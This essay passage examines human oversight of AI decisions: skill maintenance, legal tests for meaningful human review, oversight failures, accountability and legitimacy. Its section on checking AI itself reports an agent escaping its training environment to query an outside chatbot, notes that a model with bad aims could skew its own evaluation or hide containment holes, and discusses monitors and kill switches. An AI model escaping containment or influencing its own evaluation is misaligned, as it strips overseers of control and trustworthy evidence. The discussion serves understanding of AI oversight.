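An agency can find out what preserves its reviewers' skills by testing them on new cases without AI. It could assign half of them at random to monthly exercises and compare the two halves after a year. If the exercises made no difference, the agency should change or drop them. It would have to pool many reviewers' results, because a small test would miss a modest difference in skill.

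Some exercises look unlikely to maintain skill even before reviewers are tested. Reviewers can't learn from their mistakes if nobody marks their answers, and they may not be practising at all if they can quietly use AI. Exercises can also go on for too long. A toxicologist who already catches far more planted errors than the standard requires may gain nothing from another dozen, and would do more good by teaching someone else.

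Rules based on hours are particularly likely to lead to make-work, because hours are easy to record whether or not anyone learns. For airline training, the FAA allows an alternative programme, described in *AC 120 54A CHG 1*, that replaces fixed hours with training and evaluation based on proficiency. But this approach needs a well-designed test, and people may practise only what is on it.

### Which skills to let go

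Practice takes time from other work, and an organisation that tried to preserve every skill would get little benefit from AI. Hardly anyone wants accountants to practise long division in case every computer fails. Gan and Gan state that their model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of work.

Sometimes people could not take over from software however much they practised, as with the software that checked the enormous Riemann proof. Several independent proof-checking programs are a far better reserve there than mathematicians, who would do better to practise judging whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim.

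A reasonable rule is to maintain a skill when some decisions couldn't wait for a breakdown to be fixed, no other independent check could take over, and practised people would catch enough errors to matter. The case is stronger if the skill takes a long time to rebuild. An organisation should also keep the skills it needs to notice that the AI has gone wrong, because otherwise it won't know when to call on its reserve.

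By this test, the pesticide agency doesn't need to keep its staff in practice at formatting references, or at most routine reviews if it is willing to stop publishing during a breakdown. It does need staff who can advise on a chemical spill, since people may be breathing the chemical while the agency waits. It might therefore keep a few toxicologists in regular practice for emergencies and let the others concentrate on work that the checker can't do. The emergency group would have to be large enough to cover holidays, resignations and the years it takes to train a replacement.

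Students and trainees need a different rule, because they may have to learn a skill they will later hand over to AI. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) sort medical trainees' tasks by what each trainee can already do. AI can take over some tasks and work jointly with an experienced trainee on others. On a third group of tasks, AI can help, but the trainee has to do the reasoning. Trainees should learn the remaining tasks, which the paper calls "non-negotiable", from human experts, either because the tasks need human judgement or because handing them to AI would harm the trainees' development too much.

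Nobody has yet tested whether this scheme produces better doctors. It also relies on trainees to judge their own ability, which they do badly. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students, in which at least 95 per cent overestimated how well they had examined a simulated patient or taken the patient's history. A supervisor who has watched a trainee work without AI is better placed to decide which tasks the trainee can hand over to it.

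## What does the law count as real human involvement in a decision?

The pesticide agency can drop an approval step that catches no problems, unless the law requires that step. Several laws now require or reward a person's involvement in decisions that software could make alone, mostly decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. Lawmakers, regulators and judges have had to work out what counts as involvement, because otherwise an organisation could get round the rules by adding someone who only signs.

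Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes some protections depend on whether a person was involved in a decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, it must offer safeguards, including the chance to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the result. It must also give meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

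Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee takes part in refusing a loan, the applicant loses the protection of the ban and the rights that come with its exceptions. Even a few seconds of an employee's involvement could therefore leave the applicant with less legal protection than a fully automated refusal would.

### What European regulators and judges ask for

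Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities bar organisations from escaping Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the phrase and notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. That includes anything the affected person has added, according to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. Organisations should also record how far a person is involved and at what stage, as the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

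A company can also avoid responsibility by saying that a person at another company makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether someone will repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it had weighed or how. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

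In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

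The ruling does not define how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do. They did not examine whether bank staff thought about the scores, and they could not have learned this from the outcomes alone. This hardly matters for the right to an explanation, because an applicant needs to know about a score that decided her case however carefully the bank used it.

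Judges in Amsterdam had to consider what people had done in Uber's process for deactivating drivers' accounts. Several drivers whose accounts were deactivated for alleged fraud argued that an algorithm had dismissed them. Uber replied that its software only raised an alarm, after which a specialist team investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The lower court accepted Uber's description in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers had not disputed it, and Dutch civil courts treat an undisputed statement as proven.

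The drivers won on appeal in April 2023. Turner (2023) reports that the appeal court found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. Uber had said its team in Kraków investigated each case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent.

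Uber gave the two courts much the same account of the same team. The appeal judges wanted evidence that the team did what Uber described, and a good procedure on paper was not enough. This is the most demanding of the European standards because a company can't meet it just by showing how its staff are organised.

Enforcement is slow, however. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for other automated deactivations. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the authority found no human involvement in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or in temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch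 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

Some automated decisions are too numerous for anyone to review. In the collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a Dutch foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and offers them rides. If the foundation wins, it would make no sense for Uber to hire people to approve every ride. Uber would do better to show that one of the exceptions applies and give drivers a real way to contest the results.

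### The newer laws

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in the decision. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires a person who can correct a system that would otherwise run without them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

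These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has been revising the timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the British version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. New Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. They allow most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such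 as health information.

This gives British organisations less reason to pretend that a person reviewed a decision, because they can usually automate it openly. But they could still use a fake reviewer to avoid the safeguards. The Act also leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. A government could use this power to set a high standard or to accept a weak form of review.

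For now, the detailed criteria come from the UK's data protection regulator. In its guidance on AI, the regulator asks that reviewers weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

Under the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules apply to businesses that use personal information to make important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans or healthcare, but a business falls outside them if such a person is involved. Businesses covered by the rules have until 1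 January 2027 to comply.

| | European guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK regulator's guidance | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Able to change the decision | Competent and trained | Able to go against the recommendation | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data | The system's abilities and limits | All available input data and other factors | The output and other relevant information |
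| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but "necessary support" | No minimum | No minimum |
| Authority | To change the decision | To override or stop the system | To go against the recommendation | To make or change the decision |
| Actual use | More than a token gesture | Must be possible | Active, with real influence | Must analyse the output |

The texts agree closely on competence and authority, which an organisation can prove with a job description. They are vaguest about time, although a reviewer without time can't use her competence, information or authority. None sets a minimum review time, and a single figure would be hard to justify for both parking permits and child protection. A regulator could still compare the time reviewers spend on a typical case with the time it takes to read the documents.

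None of the four requires the organisation to measure how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch. A reviewer could meet every criterion in the table and still miss most errors, as reviewers in many experiments did.

### Three failures

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent too little time on claims to review them properly. In March 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple computer program, not modern AI, had flagged claims in which the treatment did not match an approved list for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening patients' files. The doctors were qualified and had the authority to approve the claims. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and that nobody went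 without care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for the treatment themselves.

In the Netherlands, the missing criterion was information. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found in 2021 that they got no explanation of why the model had given a family a high score, which left them with a poor basis for a fair review. The authority wrongly pursued more than 20,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, as harsh repayment rules and officials' own suspicions also did a great deal of damage.

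Clerks in Polish job centres had the authority to overrule a computer's decisions but rarely used it. From 2014 the computer sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could move someone to another group, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers found that clerks lacked the time to consider the result, feared that their supervisors would object if they changed it, or assumed that a computer must be objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against it.

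### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks the rules themselves are flawed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most of them rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which people can't do reliably. Such rules therefore do little to reduce errors, yet they make a flawed system look safe enough to use. Officials who would have hesitated to let an algorithm decide who goes to prison can adopt the same algorithm as an "aid" to judges. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

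Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that courts can tell a real reviewer from a symbolic one, as the Amsterdam judges did, and that organisations will have a reason to make review real if symbolic review stops working as a defence. The Uber cases only partly support this. The drivers had to lose once and appeal before anyone asked for evidence, and the fine came eight years after the first incident. Most people who are refused a loan will not go to court.

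The better reply is that human review can do some good even if it catches few errors. It seems to have reduced false accusations of fraud in Michigan, and it can give a hearing to someone whose benefits have stopped. Scrapping the requirement without replacing it would remove both protections. This is a good reason to keep a right to a hearing, but it doesn't show that routine approvals make an algorithm safe. Green's demand for evidence in advance is compatible with both points, and meeting it would fill the largest gap in the table.

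Even a well-qualified reviewer can help only with the cases that reach her. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable set-ups. All eight were about equally accurate, at 68 to 70 per cent. Yorke then applied the same rule to each, sending an answer to a person whenever the model's confidence score fell below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, the rule sent between 0.9 per cent (about 11) and 41 per cent (about 490) of the answers for review.

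Nobody reviewed those answers, so the experiment can't show which set-up would have worked best. But it shows that a technical choice an agency might make without much thought can decide whether a person sees hardly any cases or nearly half of them. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but do not consistently require agencies to report how cases reach reviewers.

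### Can review save any labour?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a more basic objection, using the police as their example. Older AI tools did one narrow job, such as estimating the probability that two photographs show the same person, with a known error rate. An officer would weigh that estimate against everything else she knew about the case. She did not have to check how the tool reached it, because her job was different from the tool's.

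General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can write the whole analysis. A police officer can find an error in its summary of a case file only if she already knows what a correct summary would contain or works it out from the file. Relins and Birks argue that in the first case she didn't need the AI, and in the second she is doing the work it was supposed to save her. The AI therefore saves labour only to the extent that police relax the review. They conclude that policies promising both full savings and real oversight are incoherent, and want police forces to pause operational use until researchers have developed ways to test these systems on police work.

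They also reject the common compromise of reviewing only high-stakes uses, because a use that looks routine can turn out to have high stakes. For example, a supervisor may rely on an incident summary to decide whether a child needs protection.

The first half of the dilemma is weak because knowing the answer and writing it down are separate kinds of work. An officer who attended a burglary knows what happened, but still has to spend 40 minutes writing it up. If an AI drafts the report from her recording and she corrects it in 15 minutes, she saves 25 minutes without giving up her judgement.

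The second half is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much quicker than finding it. An official can compare a figure with its source in seconds, even if the source took hours to find. Omissions are harder to check. To be sure that a summary of a 300-page file leaves out nothing important, the official has to read the file, and in tests both people and AI reviewers have found omissions harder to spot than false statements. Relins and Birks are therefore right about some of the work that police forces most want to hand over.

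Another reply is to oversee the process instead of every document. Ten officers could read 50 case files thoroughly each month, compare them with the AI's summaries and have the system corrected. This could improve thousands of later summaries with far less work than reading every file. It would not help someone whose summary was already wrong but wasn't among the 50, so auditing decisions about individuals needs to be paired with an easy way to object. Auditing also cannot turn an automated decision into a human one under Article 22.

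### An official with 200 decisions a day

A hypothetical official in a city housing office approves 200 AI-drafted decisions on rent support a day. She has done the job for ten years, so she is competent. Her screen shows the AI's summary and a draft letter to the tenant. The tenant's documents are one click away and take about five minutes to read. She may change any draft, but has to write a page of justification each time. Last month she approved 4,000 decisions and changed six.

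In a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes for each case. Reading the documents for all 200 would take almost 17 hours, so she can't be considering all the relevant data, even if her screen gives her access to it. She has formal authority, but using it takes time that she needs for other cases. The two minutes per case and the six changes together suggest that the computer is making most of these decisions.

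An EU court that followed the Amsterdam judges would probably treat the city's decisions on rent support as solely automated. The city would then need a law that authorises such decisions and provides safeguards for tenants. In Britain, the city could probably continue if it told tenants what it was doing and let them contest the results, unless the decisions used sensitive data, such as medical records.

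The city could also have her concentrate on the drafts that refuse or reduce support. If there are 30 of these among the 200, and the other 170 give tenants everything they asked for, she would have 14 minutes for each of the 30, enough to read the documents and telephone some of the tenants. If the law allowed it, the city would openly automate the other 170 and audit a random sample of them, since mistaken payments cost public money. It should also drop the page of justification, or require a short reason for every decision, so that agreeing with the AI is no longer easier than disagreeing.

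She could then fairly claim to be making those 30 decisions, though the city would still need to test whether she catches wrong refusals. The arrangement also depends on refusals staying rare. If the AI began refusing 100 tenants a day, she would have only about four minutes for each and could no longer read the documents. The city would need more than three officials to keep giving each refusal 14 minutes.

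## Why should people decide if AI decides better?

Suppose the pesticide agency tests its AI system on 1,000 old applications whose outcomes are now known. The system gets 20 wrong, and the agency's toxicologists got 50 wrong. If the toxicologists keep deciding on their own, the agency will make 30 more mistakes per 1,000 applications than if the system decided, and some of those mistakes will poison farm workers. Showing the toxicologists the AI's answer first may not prevent those extra mistakes, since people often overrule AI when it is right.

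*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared how well New York City judges and an algorithm far simpler than today's AI decided who should await trial in jail. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. The paper estimated that the algorithm could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The figure comes from a simulation, and the judges may have had other aims, but it suggests that human decisions kept many people in jail unnecessarily.

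Anyone who wants people to keep deciding in such cases needs a reason other than accuracy, and it has to be worth the cost.

### When the AI itself needs checking

Somebody had to choose the applications, establish the right answers and count the errors before the agency could know that the system got only 20 wrong. If the AI system did all of this itself, the agency would have no independent evidence that the system decides better. A good average is also weak evidence of how the system will behave on a new kind of chemical, or when it can detect that nobody is testing it.

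AI developers have this problem whenever they decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further or release, because the models now help with the tests. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such a role to influence its own evaluation. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the closed environment where it trains new ones, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

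It can be sensible to ask a model to look for holes in its own containment, since it may find one that people overlooked. People can confirm a reported hole whatever the model's motives, but a report that there are no holes is much weaker evidence, because a model that wanted to escape would report the same thing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before each move, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Ideally these documents would form a "safety case", a structured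 argument from evidence like those used in aviation. But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so for now its reviewers have to judge something less rigorous.

Not everyone involved in these decisions can refuse. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company set out to rewrite in August, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The advisers can object but cannot stop a release, and the leaders who can stop it also have to worry about revenue and competitors. After OpenAI paused some training in August, its former board member Helen Toner argued that what matters is whether AI companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, says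 there is no assurance that they will.

People can also stop a model that is already running. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got out of its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that a staff member acknowledged the automatic alert within three minutes. The run should have stopped by itself but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI kept its most capable models out of training and testing until 1 October, which is good evidence that people there can refuse to proceed even when that is expensive.

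The company has since described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails (OpenAI's *Control Room*). This system would have saved nearly all of those two and a half hours if staff spent most of them working out how to end the run, but very little if they spent them deciding whether to end it.

Models take an enormous number of actions during training, and nobody at OpenAI looks at each one. People make a few large decisions, such as whether to continue, release or stop, and they rely on automated monitors for much of what they know. If a monitor had missed the agent's questions, they would not have known there was anything to decide.

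Outsiders may soon have a larger part in overseeing AI companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House accord of 29 September, in which six American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January. An auditor can refuse to vouch for a company, but the refusal will stop a dangerous model only if the board, the government or a large customer acts on it.

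Auditors also need enough access to find grounds for refusing approval. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower. Staff from four organisations will work as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

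Outsiders can have influence without a veto. According to NPR, a recent outside report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's development of new models prompted calls for regulation. But outsiders' influence depends on what they can find out and publish.

Even if AI decides better on average, people need an independent way to check whether it still does, which is a good reason to leave some decisions to them. That would justify having the pesticide agency's toxicologists test the system and decide whether to keep using it, but not having them decide every application. A second AI system with different faults could also do much of the testing.

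### Who answers for the decision?

If the AI system approves a pesticide that poisons people, someone should answer for it. Philosophers and lawyers often discuss this as "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners popularised in debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it precisely, with two conditions.

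Their first condition, "tracking", requires the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine, to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the agency cares more about harm to children than about crop yields, the system's decisions should change when new evidence shows that a chemical harms children. A system that ignored such evidence would fail this condition even if it were accurate on average.

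The second condition, "tracing", is that what the system does can be traced to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An agency director who bought the system without learning its limits would not meet this condition, and neither would an engineer who understood the software but thought its use was nobody's responsibility.

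Neither condition requires a person to make each decision. A car's automatic emergency brake can meet both, while a soldier who fires at every prompt on a screen may meet neither. A powerful AI system makes tracing harder, because nobody may understand how it reaches its decisions. But a hospital director can be responsible for surgeons without being able to perform surgery herself, if she knows their records, their limits and when to suspend them. People still have to judge how much understanding is enough, and the definition doesn't settle whose reasons should count when the agency, the manufacturer and the farm workers disagree.

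When nobody meets the tracing condition, the nearest operator may still get the blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elaine Herzberg's death involved both human and machine failures. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. They also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

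Vasquez had real control for part of those 5.6 seconds and didn't use it, so blaming her was partly fair. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that seldom needs help, and the engineers and managers who arranged this had far more time to think than she did.

Responsibility is therefore a poor reason to insist that a toxicologist decide each application when the AI would decide better. Being able to blame someone for 30 extra mistakes doesn't make farm workers better off. They need a person who chose to use the system, understood its risks and has to justify that choice. They also need compensation, which the agency can owe them whether or not any individual was at fault.

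### Do citizens have a claim to human decisions?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines an expert who claims the right to rule because he knows best, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if an AI system would write better pesticide rules than any parliament, that alone wouldn't give it the authority to impose them. Citizens may reasonably want their rules to come from people they can question and vote out.

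An obvious objection is that parliaments often delegate decisions. They let experts set safety limits and formulas calculate taxes, and few people think a tax bill is illegitimate because a computer worked it out. If an elected parliament authorises an AI system to decide applications, and can withdraw that authority, accountable people have in a sense already made the decision. Estlund's question is harder to answer if parliament no longer understands what it has authorised, or if none of its members could explain why the authority should be withdrawn.

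In two cases from 2025, officials stood by documents after the reasons given in them had been discredited. In May the White House published a report on chronic disease in children by its Make America Healthy Again commission. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not seem to exist, and an epidemiologist named as the author of one said she had not written it. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues". Officials replaced the references, and the health department maintained that the substance of the report had not changed.

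In the other case, Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients for missing appointments and other obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found references in Deloitte's report to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

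It is not clear how much of either document AI wrote, and the conclusions may be right. But if officials can replace the evidence for a policy without reconsidering the policy, that evidence was probably not why they adopted it. Kasneci and Kasneci call a related problem "legitimacy laundering", in which an AI system cites real documents that give authority to a claim they don't support. This is harder to expose than a fabricated citation, because a journalist can find out in minutes that a study doesn't exist but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim.

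Better AI will make fewer such mistakes, so these cases don't settle how to judge a well-supported AI-drafted policy. Suppose a minister's AI system has recommended a limit for a pesticide in drinking water. An opponent asks in parliament why the limit isn't half as high, and the minister reads out an excellent answer that the AI has just written. Ministers have always read out answers that civil servants wrote, so requiring her to defend the policy unaided would be too strict.

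When a minister relies on a civil servant's advice, members of parliament can summon the civil servant, ask how he reached his view and hear from a rival expert. If the minister relies on an AI, they would need a similar way to question its advice, and the minister would have to be willing to change the policy if the answers were bad. The World Economic Forum article on the "oversight paradox" casts doubt on whether elected bodies can do this, because it is hard to explain the technical details of AI in terms that politicians can debate. The EU's AI Office, for example, must get much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

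Legitimacy is a strong reason for elected people to choose the aims of a policy and to be able to reverse it, and for citizens to get a hearing when a decision harms them. It is a weaker reason for an official to decide every case. If a judge would jail a New York defendant and an algorithm would release him, he might well prefer to have the algorithm decide, with a right to appeal to a judge.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

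In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future through a long series of decisions to replace them with AI, each of which looked sensible at the time.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them to do the work. Companies need workers, who can strike or leave, and governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, competition will push companies and governments to use it, because those that hold back will fall behind. As institutions need people less, people lose much of their bargaining power.

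Losses in one area would then make it harder to resist losses elsewhere. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and the companies could spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or making a bad decision. The pesticide agency could replace its toxicologists, make fewer mistakes and still contribute a little to the problem, and no test of its accuracy would reveal this.

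Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that things would go this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People would then have capable AI advisers that could warn them they were losing influence and help them prevent it. He worries more about small groups of people seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think that obedient AI would not be enough, because competition could still force people into choices they would reject if they decided together. An adviser can tell a company's owner that replacing every worker is bad for society, but she may go bankrupt if she keeps her workers and her competitors replace theirs.

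Historical evidence is mixed on whether people lose political influence when the state doesn't need their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and often neglect their citizens, whose taxes they don't need. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over many decades, found that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Governments also pay pensions to millions of people whose work they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote. Formal rights can therefore protect people who have little economic power, though no country has relied on them when almost nobody's work was needed.

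If the argument is right, it supports keeping people in positions where a refusal would matter, rather than just keeping them busy. An official who approves thirty reports without reading them contributes no expertise, but if the law requires his signature, he can still refuse to sign an order he finds monstrous. Even an otherwise empty role therefore has some value, as long as the agency can't simply replace him with someone more willing.

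### When is an unused power real?

A head of state's role can look purely ceremonial and still include real power. British monarchs have to assent to every new law, and none has refused since 1708. But constitutional lawyers also speak of "reserve powers", which a head of state hardly ever uses but keeps for an emergency. In November 1975, after the Australian Senate had blocked the government's budget for weeks, the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, used such a power to dismiss the prime minister, Gough Whitlam. No governor-general had dismissed a prime minister before, and Kerr's order took effect the same day.

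In 1990, King Baudouin of Belgium refused for reasons of conscience to sign a law permitting abortion. The ministers declared him unable to reign and signed it themselves, and parliament restored him less than two days later. His signature was legally necessary, but his refusal could not stop the law. Refusing still let him avoid endorsing something he thought wrong.

The outcomes differed because Australian officials obeyed Kerr, while Belgian ministers found a way round their king. Likewise, a person who supervises an AI system has a real power only if the system or its operators will obey her and her employer can't quickly get the same approval from someone else. She must also learn about an emergency in time and understand it well enough to act, which is hard for someone who hasn't made such a decision in years.

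A power can also have an effect without anyone using it. If developers expect a review board to reject weak evidence, they will bring better evidence, and the board may never have to reject anything. A board that approves whatever it receives would also have no rejections on its record. An auditor could distinguish the two by planting an error, such as leaving an essential test out of a set of safety documents, and checking whether the board objects.

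Emergency stops need tests too. Stan reports that California's governor signed an executive order in September directing officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Experts quoted by Bloomberg doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control them all. Regular checks could show whether the experts are right before there is an emergency.

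Kerr's decision remains controversial because an unelected official removed an elected leader, and any power strong enough to prevent a disaster can also be misused. But a reserve power that people rarely use adds far fewer mistakes than having people make every decision. Suppose the pesticide agency lets its AI system decide applications and gives the chief toxicologist the power to suspend it. If she suspends it needlessly for one month every ten years, and her staff decide that month's applications at their old error rate, the agency will make about one extra mistake in every 4,000 decisions. If the staff decided everything, it would make 120 extra mistakes. To keep the reserve power usable, the agency would have to pay for the staff to stay in practice during the other 119 months.

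## Does work lose its meaning when a machine could do it better?

An agency that keeps toxicologists in practice for an emergency may pay them for ten years without needing their decisions. They would earn a salary and keep a useful skill, but they would spend much of their day on exercises that an AI system could finish in seconds. Experiments on paid work give some idea of whether people find such work worth doing. Most jobs combine activity, pay, recognition and a product that somebody needs, and researchers have tried to study them separately.

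### Work that comes to nothing

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 40 Harvard students to build identical 40-piece Lego figures. A student earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, and could stop at any time. Finished figures piled up on the desk for half the students, while for the other half the experimenter took each figure apart as the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces.

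Students whose figures were left to pile up built 10.6 on average, while those who watched theirs being taken apart built 7.2. The pay and the task were the same, and nobody needed the figures. Apparently people can tolerate making something useless more easily than seeing it destroyed.

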